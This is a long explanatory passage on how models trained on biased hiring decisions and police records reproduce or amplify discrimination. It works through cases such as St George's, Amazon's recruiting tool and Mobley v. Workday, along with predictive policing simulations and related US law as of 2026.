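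Let $Q=1$ mean that an applicant would do well, let $D=1$ mean that the panel accepted her, and let $x$ be the information on her form. With enough records, the model's score approaches the share of applicants with form $x$ whom the panel accepted:

$$P(D=1 \mid x) = a(x)\,P(Q=1 \mid x) + b(x)\,P(Q=0 \mid x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the panel's acceptance rate among applicants with that form who would do well, and $b(x)$ is its acceptance rate among those who would not. In a hypothetical pool, men and women have the same grades, and 60% of each group would do well. The panel accepted 80% of the capable men, 40% of the capable women and 10% of the applicants of either sex who would not do well. A model given each applicant's sex would score the men 0.52 (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and the women 0.28. Both scores match the panel's acceptance rates exactly, so testing the model against past decisions would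 not reveal a problem.

A panel can make many mistakes without causing this problem. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every applicant and $a$ is larger than $b$, better applicants still get higher scores, even if the panel was far too strict.

Later job performance would be a better label than the past hiring decision, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. For the people it hired, the record is often a supervisor's rating, which is another human judgement.

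### St George's Hospital Medical School

An early and well-documented case comes from St George's, a London medical school. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview. The school also hoped the program would remove inconsistencies between selectors. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes the case.

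Franglen studied how the staff made their choices, then wrote a program with rules to imitate them. He kept adjusting the rules, and by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection. The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record.

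In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year (3%) may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of all applicants, so 60 missed interviews would be roughly one for every eight it held.

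Franglen built the rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the modern sense, but he adjusted them until they agreed with past decisions, as training does, and the result was the same. The high correlation measured how closely the program copied the panel, including its prejudice, although it looked like proof that the program worked. The main difference from a modern system is that somebody had to decide to infer race and put it into the rules, whereas a trained model can pick up a substitute for race without anyone intending it.

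According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. That is probably right about where the bias came from, but it may understate the program's effect. Human selectors vary, so an applicant with a foreign surname might have been assessed by one who didn't hold it against her. She lost that chance once the program made every first decision. On the other hand, written rules are easier to inspect than a selector's private reasons. The editorial notes that people had long suspected discrimination in medicine but that it "has now been proved".

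Before the rules became known, the school's intake would have raised little suspicion. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Nobody could judge from these figures whether selection was fair without knowing how many people from each group had applied, so the commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form. It also criticised the staff, many of whom did not know what the program contained, while those who did failed to report the bias. The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

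### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case in hiring is an experiment at Amazon. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on anonymous accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

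The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system wasn't treating men and women equally for software and other technical jobs. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing a programming language, counted for little, as one would expect, because they do little to separate successful applicants from the rest.

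Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models might still sort candidates in other ways that could be discriminatory. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

A shortage of women in Amazon's data need not produce a penalty by itself, though it is often given as the explanation for this case. If 1,000 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each, a model that compares successful résumés with unsuccessful ones will find that résumés containing "women's" succeeded about 10% of the time, like the rest. With so few women the estimate will be unreliable, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. Such a model would learn a consistent penalty only if women had been less successful in the records.

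A shortage of women would be enough to cause bias if the model were trained only on past hires and scored new résumés by their similarity to those hires' résumés. Of the 110 people hired in this example, 100 are men, so a word found only on women's résumés would make a candidate look unusual. Goodman favours a similar explanation in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, arguing that a tool that looks for résumés resembling its training data will almost inevitably reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin's sources did not specify what label the models had learned to predict, so either explanation is possible.

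Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at them when searching for new hires, but never relied solely on the rankings. No one has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

Amazon's tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of posts, and the sources said Amazon shut the project down when the results were almost random. This is consistent with the reported gender bias, because a score can consistently penalise women and still be almost useless for identifying qualified applicants. But it makes the tool a poor example of an otherwise accurate model with one flaw, and the project might well have failed even if every applicant had been a man.

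### Why deleting the gender column fails

An obvious precaution is to hide gender from the model. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are all equally qualified, and past panels accepted 40 of the men and 20 of the women. A certain word appears on the résumés of 60 of the women and none of the men. The panels ignored the word, accepting 20% of the women who had it and 20% of those who didn't.

| | Number | Accepted by past panels | Score from a model that sees only the word |
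|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.343 |
| Women without the word | 40 | 8 | 0.343 |
| Women with the word | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |

The developer deletes the gender column and trains a model whose only input is whether the word is present. Of the 60 people with the word, the panels accepted 12, so the model scores them 0.20. Of the 140 people without it, the panels accepted 48 (40 men and 8 women), so the model scores them 0.343. The average score is 0.343 for men and 0.257 for women (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.343). The word has become a proxy for gender, so it lowers a candidate's score even though it had no effect on the panels' decisions about women.

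Deleting the column narrowed the gap in average scores from 0.20 to about 0.086. But employers usually use scores to rank people, which can produce a quite different result. Suppose there are 60 interviews, as many as the people the panels accepted. All of them go to the 140 people without the word, who share the highest score. The employer picks among them at random and can expect to interview about 43 men and 17 women. The panels had accepted 20 women, so women as a group do slightly worse than they did under the prejudiced panels, and the 60 women with the word have no chance of an interview. Leaving the gender column in would have been worse, because all 60 interviews would have gone to men.

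The developer could delete the word too. If the model had no other information, it would then score everyone 0.30. But a real résumé contains many other clues to gender. If a second word appears on the résumés of 50 women and no men, and the panels ignored that one as well, the model will again score those women 0.20 and everyone else 0.333. The gap between men's and women's average scores is then 0.067, not much smaller than before. Amazon's models recognised 50,000 terms, and a model can also combine terms that individually reveal little about gender.

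Including the gender column can help remove the bias. A model trained on both gender and the word learns that men scored 0.40 and women 0.20, and that the word made no difference. The developer could then score every candidate as the average of a man and a woman with the same résumé, which gives everyone 0.30. This works here because the panels discriminated only by gender. If they had also disliked the word, the penalty for it would remain. An employer might hesitate to put gender into a hiring model for fear of being accused of intentional discrimination.

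### When a biased rating counts as job-related

US law covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral excludes one group more than another. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the disparate impact doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

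A disparate impact case has up to three steps. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory practice that would have served its purpose.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a model trained on biased data can pass the second step of a disparate impact case, in which a court asks whether the model predicts something relevant to the job. If the court accepts that it does, an accurate model will usually pass, even if its accuracy comes from reproducing past prejudice.

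Suppose an employer trains a model to predict supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors rate women lower than men who do equally good work. The employer then tests the model on new staff and finds that it predicts their ratings well. This test can't detect the supervisors' prejudice, just as agreement with the panel at St George's couldn't reveal the panel's.

The third step is difficult for a similar reason. In the résumé example, a model that scored all 200 equally qualified people 0.30 would be fair to both groups, but its average squared error against the panels' decisions would be 0.210, compared with 0.206 for the model that penalises the word. An employer could truthfully say that the fairer model was less accurate. To rebut this claim, the applicant would need a measure of who was actually qualified, and often nobody has recorded one.

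Barocas and Selbst's argument depends on a court accepting the rating as it stands, but an applicant can challenge the rating. Federal agencies foresaw this problem in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, an employer that tests a hiring method against job performance should check its measure of performance for anything that unfairly lowers one group's scores, and take particular care with supervisors' ratings. Such a check would counter Barocas and Selbst's argument, but somebody has to do it and a court or agency has to insist on it.

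### Federal policy in 2026

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led both the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using the disparate impact theory.

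On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion to the EEOC. Bloomberg Government described it as declaring disparate impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional. The Justice Department itself announced a narrower finding, that the EEOC's guidelines on this liability were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race.

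The opinion by the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026) leaves little room for disparate impact claims. Under it, an employer has to show only that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". Selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are "presumptively job-related", and only irrational or arbitrary practices can lead to liability. The applicant must also offer evidence of an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

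This reading makes the problem Barocas and Selbst described considerably worse. A model that predicts supervisors' ratings is neither irrational nor arbitrary, however biased the ratings are. The "equally effective" standard is also hard to meet if the employer measures effectiveness by agreement with those ratings.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII, and that applicants can still bring their own disparate impact claims or use state law. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stops testing its hiring methods because the government has lost interest could still lose a private lawsuit.

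The EEOC has since moved to withdraw its guidelines on hiring tests. In the autumn it sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines. These include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. In the résumé example, the model would interview 17% of women and 43% of men, so the women's rate is 40% of the men's.

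On the same day, the commission voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, as NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports. The EEOC had used these figures since 1966 to look for signs of discrimination. In the St George's case, by contrast, Britain's commission had asked for more data on race because it couldn't monitor admissions without them.

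### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American lawsuit over a hiring model is a private one, so it continues whatever the EEOC does. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time.

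Only the claim about training data concerns sample bias. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so it learns to prefer people like those already there. Workday disputes this, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, says the plaintiffs allege that the tools rely on biased data or mimic earlier discriminatory hiring.

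The plaintiffs also point to possible proxies. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race. In an amended complaint in March 2026, they alleged that the tools take in employment gaps and patterns of medical leave, which often go with conditions such as cancer and asthma.

Workday told HR Dive (2026) that it doesn't train its recruiting tools to use or detect an applicant's race, age or disability. This is an incomplete defence against a claim of disparate impact, because the model in the résumé example didn't use gender either. But that doesn't mean Workday's tools discriminate. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those on a résumé and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. If it does only that, an employer's past hiring decisions may have little influence on it. What Workday trained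 each tool on is therefore a central question, which the court has not yet answered.

The court has made several rulings but has not decided whether the tools discriminate. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claim to go ahead and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains her holding that a software company can itself be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates.

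Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, describes how the judge limited Workday's responsibility. Workday may be responsible for what its own AI does, but not for criteria that an employer chose. Similarly, a spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be responsible if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, known as a collective. The standard for this step is low, "loosely akin to plausibility" (quoted in midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. She also dismissed some other claims then, but in June she let claims under California law proceed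 (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). In July the court refused to let Workday appeal on the age question before the case ended.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and moved to decertify the age collective. If the motion succeeds, the 15,000 would have to sue individually. The court will hear both matters on March 9, 2027.

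Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments against the class action. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the case, and that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. The three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

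That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications end in rejection or silence whether or not software is involved. To show that the tools made no difference, one would have to compare the rates for similar applicants at the two sets of employers. For the same reason, Mobley's rejections prove little by themselves. By the plaintiffs' own figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one applicant in 2,700 would get 100 rejections in a row. But applicants' chances differ greatly, and those with poor chances send the most applications, so long runs of rejections must be fairly common.

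Better evidence probably exists, but the plaintiffs have not been able to get it. According to Strydom, the court refused in 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which belong to the employers. It also ruled that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are privileged, because the company's lawyers had arranged them to give legal advice. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and would not give an opinion on causation. But the data the expert received contained no ages, so the lack of an age analysis is not evidence that the tools treat older applicants fairly.

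### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, requires some of the evidence missing in *Mobley*. An employer may not use an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring decision unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

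The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. For tools that only give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Like demographic parity, these ratios don't depend on the label, so prejudice in a supervisor's labels can't hide a tool's bias. However, a low ratio may also reflect a real difference in qualifications.

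The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so an audit would not have helped with Mobley's age claim. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued could use that result as evidence.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

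## Police records and predictions that reinforce themselves

Police records cover only some of the crimes that happen, and which ones they cover depends partly on where the police patrol. An offence that nobody reports and no officer sees leaves no record. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen. The police then patrol those places, and what they find goes into the records used for the next forecast. Researchers call it a feedback loop when a model's decisions determine the data it is next trained on.

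### Crimes that officers discover and crimes that residents report

A crime can enter the records in two ways. A victim or witness may report it, which is how the police usually learn of a burglary or a stolen car. Or an officer may discover it, as often happens with drug possession and drunk driving. Which crimes officers discover depends directly on where they go.

Suppose two areas each have 1,000 drug offences a month, and the officers in each patrol car find 2% of the offences in their area. With three cars in the first area and one in the second, the police will record 60 offences in the first and 20 in the second. If they then divide the cars in proportion to the records, they will again send three and one, and next month's figures will seem to confirm the decision. If they instead send all four cars to the area with more recorded crime, they will find no offences in the other area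 because no one is patrolling it.

This is measurement bias, so collecting ten more years of records in the same way would not reduce it.

### The Oakland simulation

The best-known study of the problem is *To predict and serve?* by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016). Measuring the bias in police records would require a complete list of crimes to compare them with, and no such list exists. For drug use, however, Lum and Isaac could estimate one from a health survey.

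Lum and Isaac began with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a set of imaginary residents who match the real ones statistically. According to the American Mathematical Society, each imaginary resident had a sex, age, race, household income and home location, based on the 2010 census. Lum and Isaac then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate the chance that a person with each combination of characteristics had used illegal drugs. They added up these chances to estimate the number of drug users in each square on a map of the city.

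Estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly across Oakland, with more where more people lived, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac next gave the police's drug records to an algorithm that PredPol, a large seller of predictive policing software, had published. It calculates the expected rate of crime in each area $r$ at time $t$:

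$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the area's usual rate, and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there. Each recorded crime raises the forecast, and the rise fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The constant $\theta$ is the expected number of further crimes that one crime sets off. The idea comes from earthquake research, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and no information about race.

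For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols. Black people would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly the same for all three groups. Location was a close enough proxy for race to produce this disparity.

In the first version of the simulation, extra patrols did not change how many crimes the police recorded. In the second, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in every flagged square and used the higher counts in the next day's forecast. The predicted gap between flagged and unflagged squares was wider than in the first version. They concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

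Lum and Isaac's estimate of drug use depends only on residents' characteristics and national survey answers, so it could not reveal a neighbourhood where drug use was unusually heavy for some local reason. The police may also care more about dealing, or using drugs in the street, than about drug use in general. People may lie in a survey, though they have more reason to hide drug use from the police, as Lum and Isaac point out. But it would take a very large error to account for a 200-fold difference in arrests.

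It is less clear how much the simulation shows about real forecasts. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol has said that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. Replying to critics in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac explain that the Oakland data included drug reports that led to no arrest. This answers the objection about arrests but not the one about drug offences. The study is therefore good evidence of what would happen if a police force gave its drug records to such an algorithm, but much weaker evidence about burglary forecasts.

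### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the feedback loop mathematically. In its model, a police officer visits one of two areas, A or B, each day. An urn contains a red ball for every crime recorded in A and a black ball for every crime recorded in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

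The share of red balls is therefore both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would equal its share of crime. Ensign and colleagues assume, in the police's favour, that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at its true rate.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols. In the model, each area's share of patrols settles in the long run, but at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on how many red and black balls the urn starts with. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so A is as likely to end up with 90% of the patrols as with half. If it starts with ten of each, A's final share will be between about 29% and 71% in 95% of cases.

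A past imbalance also persists. If the police had previously recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B because they patrolled A more, A will on average keep 60% of the patrols indefinitely. If the officer instead chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin, the records would gradually reflect the areas' equal crime rates.

Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Area A has 10/21 of the crime, so it should get 47.6% of the patrols, but its share eventually falls to zero. The black balls, which represent B, multiply at a slightly higher rate than the red balls, which represent A, just as money earning 11% interest eventually far exceeds money earning 10%.

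B's share can grow very slowly, however. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and we ignore chance, the police have to record about 30,000 crimes before B's share reaches two thirds. It grows faster in a model that discards old records, as PredPol's does, because each new record then counts for more.

Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data to simulate a version in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the busiest area of Oakland and only 7 in another that the researchers picked at random, but the estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. The busiest area should have received 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. It also ended up with all of them when compared with the second-busiest area, though its share should have been 56.7%.

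**Adding reported crimes.** Residents also report crimes, and in the model they do so wherever the officer happens to be. Let $w_d$ be the weight that the forecast gives to discovered crimes and $w_r = 1 - w_d$ the weight it gives to reported ones, and suppose both occur at the true crime rates, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$. If $x$ is A's share of the patrols, the split is stable when A's share of new records is also $x$:

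$$x = \frac{w_d\lambda_A x + w_r\lambda_A}{w_d\big[\lambda_A x + \lambda_B(1-x)\big] + w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}$$

In the top line, A's discovered crimes depend on its share of patrols, but its reported crimes do not. If B has the higher crime rate, the solution is

$$x^* = m - \sqrt{m^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}, \qquad m = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{w_d(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}$$

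where $\lambda^* = \lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$ is the share that A ought to get. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, $\kappa$ is 0.105/0.005, or 21, and $m$ is 11. A's share is then $11 - \sqrt{121-10}$, which is 0.464. Other weights give the following results.

| Weight on discovered crimes | Area A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
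| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that including reported crimes reduces the problem without removing it. At equal weights, the remaining error in this example is only about one percentage point, but it grows when the areas differ more. For the busiest area of Oakland and the randomly chosen one, the formula gives about 66% at equal weights, compared with the correct 61%. A runaway loop is mainly a danger for forecasts that rely heavily on crimes officers discover.

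### Discounting discoveries in heavily patrolled areas

If the police go to A 90% of the time, they will discover many crimes there simply because they are there so often. To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose randomly discarding 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B.

With crime rates of 10% and 11%, an average day then adds 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0090 records for A and 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099 for B. The ratio is 10 to 11, the same as for the true crime rates. It is the same for any split of patrols, so the forecast moves towards the right answer wherever it starts. This discount isn't necessary for reported crimes.

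A police force could keep all its records but give less weight to each crime officers discover the more often they visit the area. This is a form of reweighting, which survey researchers also use when some people were more likely than others to be in their sample.

The correction changes only the data that goes into the software, so a police force could use it without the seller's help. Ensign and colleagues tested it by running PredPol's algorithm for a simulated year, 300 times. Without the correction, the share of patrols varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right value. With it, the share still varied but stayed around that value.

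To apply this correction, the police would have to record how each crime came to light and how often they patrolled each area. The correction can't help an area that the police never visit, because there are no discoveries there to count. It also doesn't adjust for what officers do once they arrive. If they search more people in one area, or make arrests there for things they would overlook elsewhere, each visit will still produce more records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if discoveries and reports do not follow the true crime rates.

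### When victims report at different rates

Sellers of predictive policing software have responded to these studies by saying that their systems rely on crimes reported by victims. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines whether this solves the problem, using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, between 13% and 33% of people who had been victims of a crime in the first half of that year said they had reported it to the police.

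In Usaquén, a district in the north of Bogotá, 18% of residents had been victims of crime, the highest share in the city, but only 13% of those victims had reported it. In Kennedy, in the south-west, 13% had been victims and 28% of them had reported it. The police would hear from about 2.3 victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, so Usaquén would appear safer even though a larger share of its residents had been victims.

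Akpinar and colleagues then simulated six years of crime to match the survey. They trained a model similar to PredPol's and had it choose the 50 most dangerous one-kilometre-wide squares in the city each day. When they trained it on all crimes, it chose about the right number of squares in every district, but when they trained it only on reported crimes, it chose 20% of the right number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. To be chosen, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported the crime, needed on average 2.7 times as much crime as a square in Kennedy.

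None of this involved a feedback loop, since the simulated patrols had no effect on the records. The simulation was also an easy test for the software, because the artificial crimes followed the kind of pattern the model assumes.

Dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate only partly corrects for unreported crime. Akpinar and colleagues found that this brought the number of squares selected in most districts closer to the truth, but often selected the wrong squares. The correction scales up every square in a district by the same factor, so it can't be used to identify which squares had the unreported crimes. That would take a separate survey in each of several hundred small areas.

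The direction of this bias is hard to predict. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial combinations. They also note that studies have not consistently linked a neighbourhood's poverty to lower reporting. These findings don't fit the expectation that victims in poor or mainly Black neighbourhoods report less because they trust the police less. Relying on victims' reports might therefore send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods in some cities and too few in others, where victims would have less protection.

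A reported crime enters police records only if the police accept the report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) describes research in Kensington, where the police were more likely to record complaints from middle-class residents and tended to reject those from the white working class. People in racially mixed communities were also less willing to report crimes. A low number of records could therefore result from little crime, few reports or many rejected reports. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose reporting differs from that of similar areas, but notes that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

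### The Baltimore simulation

Ensign and colleagues kept crime rates constant, but real crime patterns change over time. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used actual crime records from Baltimore, Maryland, to compare PredPol's algorithm with traditional hot spot policing, in which police go where crime has recently been most concentrated. The study included two versions of the hot spot method, one using a month of records and the other using a year or more.

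Each simulation covered 300 days, starting in January 2019. Every day, the method being tested assigned officers to neighbourhoods, and each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood. Only crimes that officers detected or residents reported went into the data for later days. The researchers tested each method in eight settings, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, residents' reports included or left out, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

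PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, measured by the share of crimes that officers detected. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their share of police relative to their share of crime. However, it was the most likely to make the distribution of police between individual neighbourhoods more unequal over the 300 days. This happened in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month hot spot method and three under the hot spot method with more history. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods, relative to crime, widened in six settings under PredPol, four under the one-month method and six under the method with more history.

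PredPol tended to shift police towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. The racial gap in policing sometimes shrank for a while, typically because police were shifting towards the neighbourhoods that had started with fewer. Semsar and colleagues warn that the gap might have reopened in the other direction in a longer simulation.

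The finding about white neighbourhoods needs some caution. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, an assumption they say is untrue. If the Baltimore police had recorded too many crimes in Black neighbourhoods, a distribution of officers that matched the records would send too many there but still count as fair in the simulation. They also gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate and assumed that patrols don't prevent crime. Their 50% chance of detection per officer is probably far too high, which would make the feedback stronger than in reality.

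The comparison with hot spot policing is still useful, because a city that gives up predictive software has to decide where to send its officers some other way. If it uses the same records, it can have the same problem.

### The Los Angeles field trial

A field trial in Los Angeles tested this more directly because it involved real patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed arrests in three divisions of the city's police department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and were encouraged to patrol them when they had spare time. An algorithm of PredPol's type picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had picked the boxes.

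Across the three divisions, the ethnic make-up of arrests was about the same on the algorithm's days as on the other days, and it did not differ significantly inside the boxes either. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 169 to 326, after adjusting for the smaller number of algorithm days in one division. But the algorithm's boxes also had about twice as much reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

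These results are somewhat reassuring, but the samples inside the boxes were small. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests in boxes, the Black share of those arrests was 70% on the analysts' days (71 of 102) and 76% on the algorithm's days (158 of 208). Allowing for chance, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The samples for whole divisions are larger but not very informative. Only about 6% of the arrests on the algorithm's days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely have affected the overall share.

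The design also limits what the trial can show. It compared an algorithm with an analyst, so if both sent officers to neighbourhoods that the police already patrolled too much, the results would show no difference between them. The trial also could not test for a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same places. Crimes recorded on one kind of day became part of the history available on the other, so any bias that built up over the months could have affected both.

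The forecasts also used data only on burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a police force uses arrests or offences over which officers have more discretion. In a note in the published version, they disclose that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Random assignment makes it harder for such an interest to affect the results, though the interest may influence which questions researchers ask.

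The working paper *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) estimates what happens when a PredPol forecast box appears on an officer's map. It compares boxes that the police received with similar boxes that they did not. This was possible because in November 2019 a large, unnamed American police force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes in its PredPol forecasts. The software kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes in the background, but officers no longer saw them.

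Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or roughly 30%. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no similar fall for Black people. Arrests in traffic incidents rose disproportionately for Black people, though the evidence for this is weaker. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so he assumed they followed their maps.

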